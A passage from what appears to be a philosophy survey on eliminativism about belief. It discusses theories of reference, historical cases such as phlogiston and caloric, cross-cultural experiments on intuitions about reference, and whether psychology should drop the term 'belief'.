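Folk psychology often predicts behaviour correctly, but this does not settle which case it resembles, because the phlogiston and caloric theories also made successful predictions. Some of its general patterns may survive in a later science, but that would not settle the question either, because some patterns from discarded theories have survived too. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial structural similarities between the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory, and between the caloric theory and the modern theory of heat. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, even argues that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can be regarded as referring.

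On the other side, eliminativists must show more than that neuroscientists cannot translate folk psychology into their own terms. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* compares this with genetics, where the failure to reduce classical genetics to molecular genetics is no reason to abandon the classical theory. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* notes that there are still tables and chairs, even though quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary ideas about medium-sized objects.

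What is left when the errors are removed matters more. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", and atoms turned out to have parts, but there really are tiny particles that make up ordinary matter and combine to form different substances. So even a prominent error in a theory need not mean that the things it describes don't exist. "Belief" would be like "atom" if psychologists found one kind of inner state that perception produces and that guides what people say, infer and do, even if those states were not separate causes.

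Nothing plays the main role that the old theory gave phlogiston, which was to leave bodies as they burn. Burning bodies instead take something from the air. "Belief" would be like "phlogiston" if psychologists found that our ordinary view of belief was similarly backwards. For example, people might act because of many unrelated processes and only afterwards make up the beliefs that they cite as reasons. It would also be doubtful that "belief" refers if speech, inference and action turned out to have quite different causes, with no state that connects them. A successor theory could then explain what people do without anything like belief, just as better theories explain illness and crop failure without witches.

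If Ramsey and colleagues are right about how memory works, however, the closest comparison may be caloric, a special fluid that scientists once thought hot bodies contained. They later discovered that a body's heat is the motion of its molecules. They gave up the fluid but did not conclude that nothing is hot. Similarly, the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained contains no separate item for "dogs have fur", but because of its training it correctly answers that dogs have fur. If people are like this, there may be no separate things in their heads to call beliefs, although it is still true that they believe that dogs have fur.

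On this comparison, one of Stich's two wordings of eliminativism does not imply the other. "There are no beliefs" could be true if it means that there are no such separate items, but it would not follow that "believes that dogs have fur" is never true of anyone. An eliminativist could reply that "believes" differs from "hot", because to say that someone believes something is already to say that they have a separate inner state. Whether that is right depends on which assumptions are essential to the word, which we can't determine from the example of heat.

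### Limits of the historical method

Philosophers often choose their historical cases to make a point. Bishop notes that Laudan picked the theories on his list because their central terms did not refer. A list chosen this way cannot show how often the terms of false theories fail to refer.

We also can't infer that beliefs probably do not exist just because most theories in history have been discarded. Bishop credits Marc Lange with an example from baseball. Most managers in the history of the game have losing records, but most of those employed at a given time usually have winning records, because teams replace losing managers sooner. Bad theories may likewise make up most of the historical total because scientists replace them quickly. Folk psychology has lasted a long time, though this could also be because until recently nobody had much to replace it with.

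A deeper difficulty is that the test requires an independent way to determine what exists. Bishop proposes one that doesn't rely on a theory of reference. To find out whether the ether exists, we assume that current physics is true, list everything it uses to explain light, and ask whether each item is the ether, regardless of what physicists call it. Cohnitz doubts that we can answer these questions without a theory of what the old word would have referred to. Bishop had already considered a similar objection and pointed out that people have understood words for centuries without knowing any theory of reference.

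Bishop's point is convincing for the ether, but he admits there are hard cases. One is Putnam's example in which the things we have always called cats turn out to be robots. Bishop is undecided about whether cats would then exist. If folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, "belief" may be another hard case, and his procedure would then give no clear answer. Psychologists could list every state that helps explain behaviour and still disagree about whether any of them is belief.

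The same facts can also be described in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparing sensations with Zeus's thunderbolts makes it unclear how eliminating something differs from reducing it to something else. Someone could say that the thunderbolts are electrical discharges, or that there are only electrical discharges and no thunderbolts. Anyone who uses the example as a test has to choose one of these descriptions first.

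Finally, one theory of reference may not suit every case. According to *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning*, we may need incompatible theories of reference to make sense of how different chemical theories describe the world. If so, a theory of reference that gives the right result for "atom" might be wrong for "phlogiston", and its success with either term would be weak evidence that it is right for "belief".

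## Surveys of what people take words to refer to

Philosophers who test theories of reference on words like "phlogiston" or "atom" usually rely on their own judgements about what those words referred to. Since the early 2000s, researchers have run experiments to find out whether other people judge differently, first about names and later about words for kinds of things.

### Why intuitions count as evidence

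Philosophers of language seldom explain how they know which theory of reference is right. Mallon and colleagues call the usual approach the method of cases. A philosopher describes a real or imaginary situation and asks what a word would refer to in it. Under this method, the best theory is the one that best fits the intuitions of competent speakers. An intuition is a fairly immediate judgement, such as that "Madagascar" now refers to the island, whatever it referred to before.

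According to Stich, these judgements matter most plausibly because folk semantics guides them, much as an unstated grammar guides judgements about sentences. English speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could state the rule it breaks, and linguists use such reactions to work out the rules. On this view, a philosopher's theory of reference is a psychological theory, and it is correct if it describes folk semantics correctly.

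Folk semantics might be wrong, as folk physics is wrong about how some objects move. Cohnitz doubts this, because people created language to communicate, and it is hard to see how a word could refer to something regardless of how they intend and use it. He adds that such an error would make no difference to the debate about beliefs. If everyone understood "belief" as the description theory says, they would take "there are no beliefs" to mean that nothing fits the description, even if some hidden fact made the causal-historical theory true. If nothing did fit it, they would be right about the mind and wrong only about reference.

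### Stich's pilot study and the case for indeterminacy

Stich once began collecting data on folk semantics himself. He told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or what Mendel had said about genes, and then what modern science says. He asked them to assume that modern science is correct and say whether Democritus or Mendel was referring to the same things as modern scientists are. He also used some made-up examples. In a passage from *Deconstructing the Mind* that Cohnitz quotes, Stich recalls that he dropped the project after a preliminary analysis of about a hundred responses. People agreed very little, and he could find no principles behind their answers. He concluded that there are probably no widely shared principles for deciding what the words in mistaken theories refer to.

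A preliminary look at an abandoned study is weak evidence. Stich's 1991 argument that eliminativism may be neither true nor false relies on people's lack of clear intuitions about words in badly mistaken theories, and doesn't mention the study. Stich expected this lack of intuitions because everyday theories develop to deal with everyday situations, and hardly anyone needs to know what a word refers to after the theory behind it has failed. Papineau reached a similar verdict on eliminativism without relying on intuitions about reference.

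The pilot study found that people disagree, but the 1991 argument depends on people having no clear view. If half of the people are sure that Democritus was referring to atoms and half are sure that he was not, each half may have a definite folk semantics. They would then mean different things by "refer", or by "atom". It follows that nothing in people's folk semantics settles the matter only if individuals are unsure. A survey that makes people choose between two answers cannot show whether they disagree or are unsure, because people with no view still have to pick an answer.

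### Kripke's two stories

Most of the later experiments use stories modelled on two of Kripke's. In the first, all that people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really proved it, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If "Gödel" refers to whoever fits the description, people who use the name have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they have not, and nearly all philosophers agreed, including most of his opponents.

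The second story is about Jonah. In Kripke's version, the biblical account is a legend that grew up around a real person, and nobody was ever swallowed by a great fish. Another version includes a real survivor. In Kripke's version, the description theory implies that "Jonah" refers to nobody. Kripke found it more natural to say that Jonah existed but did none of the things people say he did.

The eliminativist's claim about "belief" is more like the Jonah story, because eliminativists think that nothing fits folk psychology, not that some other state fits it better than the one people have been responding to.

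### The 2004 experiment

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, tested whether people outside philosophy share Kripke's intuitions. Cultural psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Since reference depends on fit in the description theory and on causation in the causal-historical theory, Machery and colleagues predicted that Westerners would give more causal-historical answers than East Asians.

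They gave four stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, where teaching is in English. Two of the stories followed the Gödel pattern. One was Kripke's own, with a student called John who has learnt only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the other, a Hong Kong schoolgirl called Ivy has learnt only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih first determined the exact times of the solstices, but he had in fact stolen the discovery from an astronomer who died soon afterwards. For each story, the participants had to say whether the student, when using the name, is talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who stole it.

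The other two stories followed the same pattern as the Jonah story. In one, German students believe that a merciless warrior called Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany. In fact nobody did this, and the legend began with Raditra, a gentle nobleman in what is now Poland, whose deeds and name storytellers gradually changed. In the other, centuries of retelling turned a kind monk into a nobleman who robbed the rich for love of a minister's daughter. Participants had to say whether a student who uses the legendary name is talking about the real person behind the legend or about a fictional person who does not exist.

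Each causal-historical answer scored 1 and each descriptive answer scored 0, so each participant scored from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories. The table shows the average scores and the corresponding shares of causal-historical answers.

| Stories | Students at Rutgers | Students in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel pattern | 1.13 (about 56%) | 0.63 (about 32%) |
| Jonah pattern | 1.23 (about 61%) | 1.32 (about 66%) |

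The two groups differed significantly on the Gödel stories, whether the stories were analyzed together or separately. An earlier trial with two other Gödel stories had given a similar result, with 19 students at the College of Charleston averaging 1.42 and 32 in Hong Kong averaging 0.65. The groups did not differ significantly on the Jonah stories, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

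Machery and colleagues suggest two explanations. The Jonah stories may have been too long and complicated to give usable results, or people may have been reluctant to say that a speaker is not talking about anyone, because this seems uncharitable. The second matters for "belief". If people avoid saying that a word refers to nothing even when their folk semantics implies it, surveys will make eliminativism look less plausible than it is.

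Students within each group also disagreed a lot. Nearly half of the Rutgers students' answers to the Gödel stories were descriptive, and nearly a third of the Hong Kong students' answers were causal-historical. The authors thought it possible that even a single person has different intuitions on different occasions. The averages and standard deviations for the two Jonah stories imply that about eighteen of the Rutgers students gave the causal-historical answer to both, about eleven gave it to neither, and only one or two gave different answers to the two. They also imply that about a third of the Hong Kong students gave different answers.

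### The wording of the question and later replications

Critics soon objected that the question, which asked whom the speaker is "talking about", was ambiguous, because a speaker can be talking about one person while using another person's name. If you see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and remark that Jones is up early, you are in a sense talking about Smith, though the name "Jones" still refers to Jones. A theory of reference is supposed to explain what the name refers to, but some participants may have answered according to whom the speaker had in mind.

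Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood used further experiments to argue that the question was ambiguous and that this had affected Western participants' answers. John thinks he is talking about the person who discovered the theorem, so a participant who describes the situation as John sees it may choose the descriptive answer without accepting the description theory.

The basic finding has nevertheless held up fairly well. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013), in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, report that a team including Sytsma and Livengood found the same tendency towards descriptive answers among Japanese participants. Later studies that tried to control for the problems with the question still found differences between and within cultures. Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, judged the evidence for cross-cultural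 variation reasonably robust, but saw substantial disagreement about what it means for the study of reference. *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) is the first systematic meta-analysis of the replications. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the Gödel stories. D'Agruma (2024), in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, criticises an analysis that Ding and Liu proposed in 2022.

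The disagreement within each culture matters more to the debate about beliefs than the difference between cultures. Eliminativists and their critics mostly come from the same few countries and often from the same university departments. If people with similar backgrounds have different intuitions about the same story, a philosopher cannot settle what "belief" refers to just by reporting an intuition.

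### Words for kinds

These experiments tested names, but "is a belief" is a predicate. People might treat names and predicates differently, so studies of words for kinds are better evidence about "belief".

James Genone and Tania Lombrozo, in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, ran two experiments on concepts of natural kinds, whose members share an inner nature, and nominal kinds, whose members are grouped by definition. Both descriptions and causal history influenced people's judgements about reference, and the same person often gave weight to both. The results did not differ reliably between natural and nominal kinds. If that holds for mental states too, we may be able to predict how people will judge what "belief" refers to without knowing whether belief is a natural kind.

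Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people about Putnam's example of a liquid that is just like water except in its molecular structure. Most philosophers deny that the liquid is water, but the participants used two criteria, and it is water by only one of them. Hints in the story affected which criterion they applied. The findings also held in questions about genetically modified organisms and among graduate students at elite universities, so they are not just due to an exotic example or untrained participants.

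Putnam's liquid fits the everyday description of water but has the wrong inner nature. By contrast, the state that Lycan expects psychologists to find is what people have been responding to when they talk about beliefs, but it fits little of what they say about them. Someone could be willing to call the liquid "water" but not to call the state "belief", so experiments that ask people about Putnam's liquid do not directly show what they would say about beliefs.

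Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, cover both kinds of case by arguing that words for natural kinds sometimes have a causal-historical reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversation. Suppose that old reports of unicorns came from travellers who had seen rhinoceroses. A historian could tell a colleague that the unicorns in these reports were rhinoceroses, and then tell a child that there are no unicorns. On this view, both statements would be true.

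*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes a related claim that "water" has two extensions, one determined by superficial properties and the other by underlying essence. On either proposal, a word can apply to something in one sense but not in the other.

If "belief" works like this, a psychologist could truly say that beliefs exist when explaining what people have been responding to, and truly say that there are none when asked whether anything fits the common-sense description of beliefs. This conclusion is less drastic than Stich's, because each statement is true once the conversation makes clear which reading is meant. But if a philosopher asks whether there are beliefs without enough context to select a reading, the question may have no definite answer.

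*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports experiments on how people actually use a biological term, which again found both descriptive and causal-historical elements. The paper concludes that some kind terms are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some hybrid. If so, even very good evidence about "tiger" or "water" would not show which sort of term "belief" is.

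### From divided intuitions to the existence of beliefs

In their 2009 paper, Mallon and colleagues argue that variation in intuitions undermines all arguments from reference, including the eliminativist's and Lycan's. They assume the variation is real and consider how a philosopher could respond to it.

One option is to give up on substantive theories of reference, but arguments from reference need such a theory. Another is to choose a theory on grounds other than intuition, such as its support for a view one already holds. But someone who accepts the causal-historical theory because it implies that there are beliefs cannot use it as independent evidence that there are beliefs. The authors know of no other considerations that would justify choosing a theory, so they are sceptical of this option too.

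The remaining option is pluralism, on which a word refers in different ways for people with different intuitions. The authors imagine a Group A with descriptive intuitions about "belief" and a Group B with causal-historical ones. Suppose folk psychology is so wrong that nothing fits its description of beliefs, but people's use of the word traces back to some state. Then a member of Group A who says "Beliefs do not exist" and a member of Group B who says "Beliefs do exist" are both right. They do not contradict each other, just as someone in New York who says that it is noon does not contradict someone in Paris who says at the same moment that it is not.

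The paper raises two objections to pluralism. First, people whose intuitions about grammar differ usually speak different languages or dialects, which is why those intuitions are good evidence about grammar. But people with different intuitions about Gödel often speak the same dialect, so their intuitions may reflect their culture or philosophical commitments rather than reference.

Second, pluralism implies that philosophers who seem to disagree about beliefs may be talking past each other, and that nobody can tell when this is happening. To find out which group a person belongs to, we would have to ask them about a very large number of cases. We can't infer it from the theory they state. Before Kripke, almost every philosopher accepted a description theory, but many would presumably have had causal-historical intuitions about Gödel if someone had told them the story in 1931. The authors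 think it is absurd that people could never know whether they agree, and conclude that philosophers should give up arguments from reference.

### Cohnitz's reply

Cohnitz, replying to a draft of that paper, objects that the 2004 data are irrelevant to "belief". The experiment tested names, but arguments from reference are about kind terms. Names might also vary in ways that kind terms do not, since in some cultures a name describes its bearer. Moreover, the two groups differed significantly on the Gödel stories but not on the Jonah stories, and the dispute about beliefs is like the Jonah stories. Cohnitz complains that the 2009 paper does not mention the Jonah result.

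The comparison with Jonah is right, but it only counts against the claim about cultures. Within each group, about a third or more of the answers to the Jonah stories were descriptive. Later work on kind terms has also weakened the first objection, because descriptions and causal history both affect people's judgements about those terms too.

Cohnitz also denies that the consequences of pluralism are absurd. If two people constantly disagreed about which sentences are grammatical, we would conclude that they speak different dialects, not that their intuitions are poor evidence about how they speak. The same goes for reference. Two philosophers who seem to disagree about beliefs can compare their judgements about a range of cases. If their judgements keep diverging, they can conclude that they have been using "belief" differently. It is not strange that they have to find this out, since people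 who talk past each other never know it at the time.

This seems a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but it creates a problem for both sides. If the eliminativist and Lycan discover that they belong to different groups, their apparent disagreement about beliefs disappears. They may still agree that people have been responding to some state and that it fits folk psychology badly. They would then only have to decide how to use the word.

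### Devitt on experts and usage

Devitt thinks the Gödel story was never very important to Kripke's case. As Machery and colleagues report in their 2013 reply, Devitt relies more on ordinary examples of ignorance. Many people who have heard of Cicero could not give a description that fits only him, yet they refer to him when they use his name. Denying this would imply that many names in everyday use fail to refer to the right people.

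The 2004 team answer that such examples refute only simple description theories. A more careful theory could say that a name refers to whoever fits the experts' description, even if most speakers don't know that description. Testing that theory requires a story in which the experts are wrong too, and the Gödel story can be one. The same is true for "belief", because everyone, experts included, might be wrong about beliefs. Everyday examples in which only some speakers are ignorant don't show what, if anything, the word refers to in that case.

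Devitt also argues that if philosophers use intuitions at all, they should use those of experts, because intuitions are quick judgements that depend on a person's background theories, and experts have better theories of language. The team had rejected a similar suggestion in 2004. They found it wildly implausible that Western academic philosophers are better guides to reference than everyone else, and suspected that years of training merely reinforce the answers that teachers expect. Even if Devitt is right in general, it is hard to say who the experts on "belief" are, and many of the philosophers who know most about the subject already have a view about eliminativism.

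Devitt prefers to study how people use words instead of what they say about reference. In elicited production, an experimenter tells people a story, gets them to use the word themselves, and looks at what they use it for. Using this method, Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, found that usage counts "decisively against" classical description theories of names. The method also avoids the ambiguous question about whom a speaker is talking about. It offers a reply to the 2009 paper too, since its authors could not think of any evidence other than intuition, and usage is such evidence.

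Usage is harder to interpret in the case of "belief". People would almost certainly still say that their friends believe things after hearing that folk psychology is false. But people also say that the sun rises, which does not show that they think it moves round the earth. An experimenter would need to find out whether participants were still claiming that their friends have beliefs or just using a convenient expression.

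### Pinder's reply: choosing a meaning

Pinder tries to make the eliminativist's argument independent of surveys. In his view, whether human minds contain beliefs should not depend on how students in Hong Kong respond to a story about Gödel. He suggests that the eliminativist can propose a more exact meaning of "belief" for theoretical work, without having to discover what the word ordinarily refers to. Carnap called this explication.

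Pinder's example is "planet". Before 2006 astronomers had nine standard examples and no agreed definition. The International Astronomical Union then decided that a planet must orbit a star, be large enough for gravity to have made it round but too small to trigger fusion, and have cleared its orbit of debris, which excluded Pluto. Nobody could have refuted this decision with a survey of how people used "planet", because it was an explication, and explications are neither true nor false. Carnap judged them by their precision, their similarity to the old concept and their usefulness in research.

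Pinder argues that, by these standards, the best explication of "belief" is a descriptive one that uses the laws of folk psychology as the description, including the law that links beliefs and desires to action. "Belief" would then refer to whatever state comes close enough to satisfying those laws. Pinder compares this with a causal-historical explication and with one that uses a single short description, such as "the state of holding a proposition true". He favours the law-based explication because anyone who grasps the concept can already use it to explain and predict behaviour, as people do with the ordinary concept. It also explains how we could know about other people's beliefs. If explanations that use the laws were successful enough, that would be evidence that other people have states that satisfy them.

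The eliminativist can then argue that nothing satisfies the laws, so there are no beliefs in this sense. One objection is that people wanted to know whether there are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Pinder replies that ordinary words are rarely exact enough for serious theorising, and that nobody expects cosmologists to discuss planets in the ordinary sense.

Pinder counts the new definition of "planet" as similar to the old concept because eight of the nine standard examples remain planets. But if the eliminativist is right about the mind, the proposed definition of "belief" would exclude every standard example, so it is hard to count as similar on the same grounds. Pinder considers the related objection that a concept that applies to nothing makes a poor explication. He accepts that if another explication does better by Carnap's standards and applies to something, we should conclude that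 there are beliefs. But he thinks that someone who agrees with Churchland about the failures of folk psychology is unlikely to find one.

So Pinder shows that variation in intuitions does not defeat every argument from reference. He replaces the survey with a choice between definitions, and Lycan could also propose a definition.

### What a test on "belief" would involve

The experiments described above used names and words for kinds such as water. Groups A and B, who disagree about "belief", are imaginary, and Mallon and colleagues did not ask real people what they would say about beliefs if folk psychology turned out to be false. Evidence from other words can only suggest what people might say, especially if different kind terms work in different ways.

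A direct test could follow the questions Papineau proposed for separating defining assumptions from the rest. An experimenter could tell participants that scientists have found the inner states people have been responding to when they talk about beliefs, but that these states lack some feature people ordinarily attribute to them, such as acting as causes one at a time. Participants would then say whether this means that there are no beliefs or that people were wrong about what beliefs are like. By changing one feature at a time, the experimenter could find out which errors most affect their answers.

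Judging by earlier studies, such a test should also offer "there is no fact of the matter" as an answer and ask participants how confident they are, since Stich's claim is about uncertainty and not just disagreement. It should vary the conversation in which the question comes up, in case "belief" has two readings. It should also include a word that nearly everyone agrees refers to nothing, such as "witch", to check that participants are willing to say that a word refers to nothing.

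Some participants might find the story hard to accept, because they would have to suppose that nobody believes anything while deciding what they believe about the case. The experimenter could reduce this problem by describing a fictional community with its own word for inner states and a mistaken theory of them. But the answers would then be about the fictional word, and the experimenter would still have to show that people treat "belief" the same way.

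## Whether science can decide the question

A ball dropped by someone who is walking keeps moving forward as it falls. Many people think it falls straight down, but physicists can show that they are wrong. Perhaps scientists could correct people's ideas about reference in the same way. The disagreements that surveys find would then matter less, because surveys only record what people think reference is.

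### Looking for reference in the sciences

Stich calls this approach the proto-science project because no science yet has a theory of reference that philosophers could adopt. Physicists can say what energy is and biologists can say what genes are, but no empirical research has established whether "belief" refers. Stich suggests that philosophers could instead find a science whose explanations rely on a relation between words and things, then work out what that relation must be like for the explanations to succeed. The philosopher Robert Cummins had done something similar for mental representation.

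Some followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky think that we cannot learn how words refer from linguistics, the obvious science to consult. Stainton (2025), in *Meaning and Reference*, presents three arguments that a science of language cannot describe relations between words and things, and should not try to. On this view, a scientific theory of meaning would not pair names with objects or predicates with sets of objects. In 1996 Stich also doubted that any science makes real explanatory use of such a relation. By 2009 Devitt had persuaded him that the issue is more complex, but not that linguists need more than a deflationary notion of reference.

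The sciences might also supply too many reference relations. Stich suggested that linguistics, anthropology, evolutionary biology and the history of science could each need a different one. For example, a historian explaining why Priestley's experiments worked might link "dephlogisticated air" to the gas in his flask. An anthropologist explaining why villagers feared witches might link "witch" to their description of witches, which nobody fits. Each relation would be useful for its purpose, but neither researcher could tell us which one to use for "belief". Even if every science used the same relation, someone would still have to show that it satisfies the disquotation principle.

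### Devitt's three stages

Devitt thinks there is no special problem about which relation to study. He takes the task to be explaining the nature of reference, and is puzzled that philosophers instead try to systematise ordinary opinions about it, since nobody treats ordinary people as authorities on biology or economics. In *Intuitions* (2012), Devitt compares speakers with touch typists. A good typist may have to make the movement to find out which finger types "k". Typists produce plenty of examples to study, but their skill does not give them a correct theory of typing, and Devitt thinks the same is true of speakers and language.

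In his contribution to a volume on Stich, *On determining what there isn't* (2009), Devitt proposes to study reference in three stages:

1. Collect apparently clear cases. "Cat" refers to cats and not to dogs, for example. Ordinary people are as good as anyone at recognising such cases.
2. Examine the cases to find out what they have in common that other pairs of words and things lack.
3. Show that the relation is useful to science.

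Biologists investigated genes in much this way. Mendel's theory helped them identify genes, and molecular biologists then found out what genes are. Later discoveries can also overturn some of the original judgements, as when people learnt that whales are not fish. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics*, Devitt relies for the third stage on linguists who explain the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is true.

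Stich replies that the clear cases do not distinguish between the rival theories. The word "cat" stands in both the descriptive and the causal-historical relation to cats, so the second stage would find both relations. Devitt could add harder cases, such as Kripke's story about Gödel, where the theories give different answers. But the 2004 experiment suggests that people also disagree about these cases, and Devitt would have to justify preferring one group's judgements.

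Stich's other objection is that reference may turn out to be more than one relation. Devitt himself suspects that words such as "bachelor" refer by description, while many others refer through causal chains. This need not be a problem, since jewellers use the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a mineralogist can still settle a dispute about a stone by checking whether it is either one. With "phlogiston", however, the two relations give conflicting results, because the word is causally linked to oxygen but nothing fits its description. Devitt's three stages do not tell us which relation settles whether the word refers, and "belief" raises the same difficulty.

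Devitt could extend the second stage by asking what makes some words refer by description and others through causal chains. Perhaps "water" refers causally because people let discoveries about samples correct their descriptions of water, while "bachelor" refers by description because nobody would accept a discovery that some bachelors are married. Researchers could then study empirically how people use "belief", which would suit Devitt's preference for evidence about usage. But people have seldom had to revise their views about belief in response to discoveries about the brain, so their past usage may not show which way the word refers.

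Devitt still thinks reference is a real relation for a theory to explain. In 2025 he told Reinikainen, in *Interview with Michael Devitt on philosophy of language, Saul Kripke, and naturalism*, that he rejects Quine's deflationary view of it. But he does not want to use a theory of reference to settle whether there are beliefs. He agrees with Stich that philosophers should argue directly about what exists.

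### Jackson's proposal

Jackson proposes using the purpose of language to find which relation between words and things matters when the question is what exists. People learn a language to tell each other how they take things to be, so the relevant relation is the one that lets them do this.

Suppose a farmer tells a driver there is a sheep in the lane. The driver slows down, because the sentence conveys how the farmer takes the lane to be. If "sheep" referred to anything with the word "sheep" painted on it, the sentence would convey something else and the driver might have no reason to slow down. So the paint theory fails Jackson's test. The test is only a way to choose between candidate reference relations, and Jackson says a full theory would take a book.

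Applying the test to "belief" means asking what people convey when they say, for example, that Ann believes it is raining. They may mean that a separate state in her head represents the rain and can cause her to act, or only that she is in some condition, however her brain produces it, that will lead her to take an umbrella. Eliminativism is much easier to defend if they mean the first.

Stich objects that he can go through the eliminativist's argument without saying or writing anything. He can suppose that folk psychology is badly wrong, then ask himself whether there are no beliefs or whether there are beliefs and people were wrong about them. Jackson's account is about sounds and marks on paper, so Stich argues that it does not apply to this silent reasoning.

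One could reply that he is still thinking in English, so an account of English words also covers his thoughts. Stich is inclined to agree, because he doubts that anyone could have such thoughts without a language. But Jackson cannot give this reply, because on his account words get their reference from the thoughts people use them to express. If thoughts also got their reference from words, the explanation would be circular. Jackson therefore needs a separate account of what thoughts about beliefs refer to. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, this brings back the old problem, since there are many possible relations between thoughts and things.

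The eliminativist also has reason to resist Jackson's account because it starts with people who have beliefs and want to communicate them, and the eliminativist denies that such people exist. Jackson might be able to replace beliefs with other states that represent the world, but he would have to say what those states are.

These objections show that Jackson's test cannot settle the dispute alone, but not that it gives the wrong results for words. Knowing what people mean to convey by the word "belief" would help.

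### Choosing between "it does not exist" and "we were wrong about it"

Scientists have often had to choose between these two conclusions, and have done so without a theory of reference. If they follow a rule, philosophers could perhaps apply it to beliefs. In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich expects a pragmatic process to settle the matter, with social and political considerations playing a major part. He does not think science will settle it, even if science develops just as eliminativists expect.

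The philosopher Richard Rorty defended a similar view. *Method Before Ontology* (Tümkaya 2026) explains that Rorty thought people treat some changes of theory as eliminations and others as corrections mainly because they react to them differently, not because the changes themselves differ. Someone could in principle deny that there are tables, but nobody does because it would be too inconvenient. William Ramsey, who wrote the 1990 paper with Stich and Garon, replies that Rorty fails to distinguish two ways of dropping a word. Chemists who say "mercury" instead of "quicksilver" have only renamed something that exists, whereas astronomers stopped talking about the planet Vulcan because they concluded that there is no such planet. Ramsey is right that these cases differ, though the difference may be much less clear for a term like "belief".

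Social considerations would affect a decision about beliefs because courts ask what defendants believed and intended, and people ask similar questions when they praise or blame each other. Nothing comparable depended on caloric. If two scientific communities made the same discoveries about the brain, one might worry about the effect on the law and announce that beliefs are not what people thought they were, while the other might want to break with the past and announce that there are no beliefs.

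The communities' motives can explain which words they choose, but don't affect which states the brain has. If the discoveries leave it indeterminate whether "belief" refers, as Papineau thinks they could, the communities could both be right, each in its own sense of the word. But if the communities have discovered that nothing in people even roughly plays the role of belief, the first could keep saying that there are beliefs only by changing the meaning of the word or by saying something false.

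### Dropping a term from psychology

Psychologists can also ask whether "belief" is a useful term for their work without deciding whether beliefs exist. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish the claim that something does not exist from the claim that scientists should stop talking about it. Neither claim implies the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to keep talking about them because this helped them make predictions. Some behaviourist psychologists accepted that people have conscious experience but wanted to keep it out of science.

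There are therefore four possible positions on belief:

| | Psychologists should keep the term | Psychologists should drop the term |
|---|---|---|
| **There are beliefs** | Lycan's view: a mature psychology will reveal what beliefs are | Beliefs are like weeds, which exist but are not a useful category for science |
| **There are no beliefs** | Talk of beliefs is a useful fiction, as Mach thought talk of atoms was | Paul Churchland's view: neuroscience will replace folk psychology |

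According to Irvine and Sprevak, an argument for dropping a term usually has two parts. Its author tries to show that the term causes trouble, for example because it supports few generalisations or leads to disputes that nobody can resolve. The author also has to offer something better, since scientists seldom give up a way of working until they have an alternative.

Edouard Machery, one of the researchers behind the 2004 experiment, argued in this way about the term "concept" in his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*. Psychologists have used the term for several kinds of stored knowledge. A person may have a summary of what dogs are typically like (a prototype), memories of particular dogs (exemplars), and a theory of why dogs behave as they do. Machery argued that these have too little in common for a discovery about one to tell psychologists much about the others. Psychologists may be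 wasting their time when they argue about which of these kinds concepts really are. He recommended that they drop the word and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

This argument does not require a theory of reference. Researchers don't need to decide what "concept" refers to in order to find out whether results about prototypes also hold for exemplars. But its conclusion is only about which words psychologists should use, so someone could accept it and still hold that people have concepts.

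Jenson argues similarly against "belief", citing evidence that people's actions often don't match what they say. Moore (2021) replies in *Belief and Cognitive Science* that psychologists do not yet have well-developed categories to replace belief. One proposal separates states that a person can freely combine in reasoning from states cut off from the rest of the person's thinking, but Moore finds that the evidence suggests a continuous range rather than two groups. A category that is too coarse for one discipline may also be useful in another.

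Moore's main example is a debate about whether infants understand false beliefs. In some experiments, infants seem to expect a person to look for an object where that person last saw it, even though it has since moved. One explanation is that the infants understand that the person has a false belief. Another is that they follow a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore prefers the first explanation because it has led to more fruitful research.

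However, a theory about how infants understand beliefs does not by itself support the existence of beliefs, just as a theory about how villagers think of witches does not support the existence of witches. The research is better evidence for beliefs if psychologists also explain infants' behavior by what the infants themselves believe, and Moore argues that they do. When psychologists say that an infant "attributes" a belief to someone, he takes them to mean that the infant has a belief about what that person believes.

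Tümkaya argues that eliminativism was always mainly about how scientists should revise or retire psychological categories. On this reading, its founders would deny a thing's existence only if successful science gave them a reason to. This fits Stich's 1983 book, which argued that belief is a poor category for science. It fits his later work less well, since in 1991 he explicitly called eliminativism a thesis about what exists. Whichever claim we call eliminativism, an argument for dropping the term "belief" does not by itself show that there are no beliefs.

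### Stich's concession to Egan

If psychologists should drop "belief" when it is not useful, it matters how useful it has been. The philosopher Frances Egan put a version of this question to Stich in 2009, when she asked whether psychologists need the notion of content, or what a mental state represents. For example, the content of the belief that it is raining is that it is raining.

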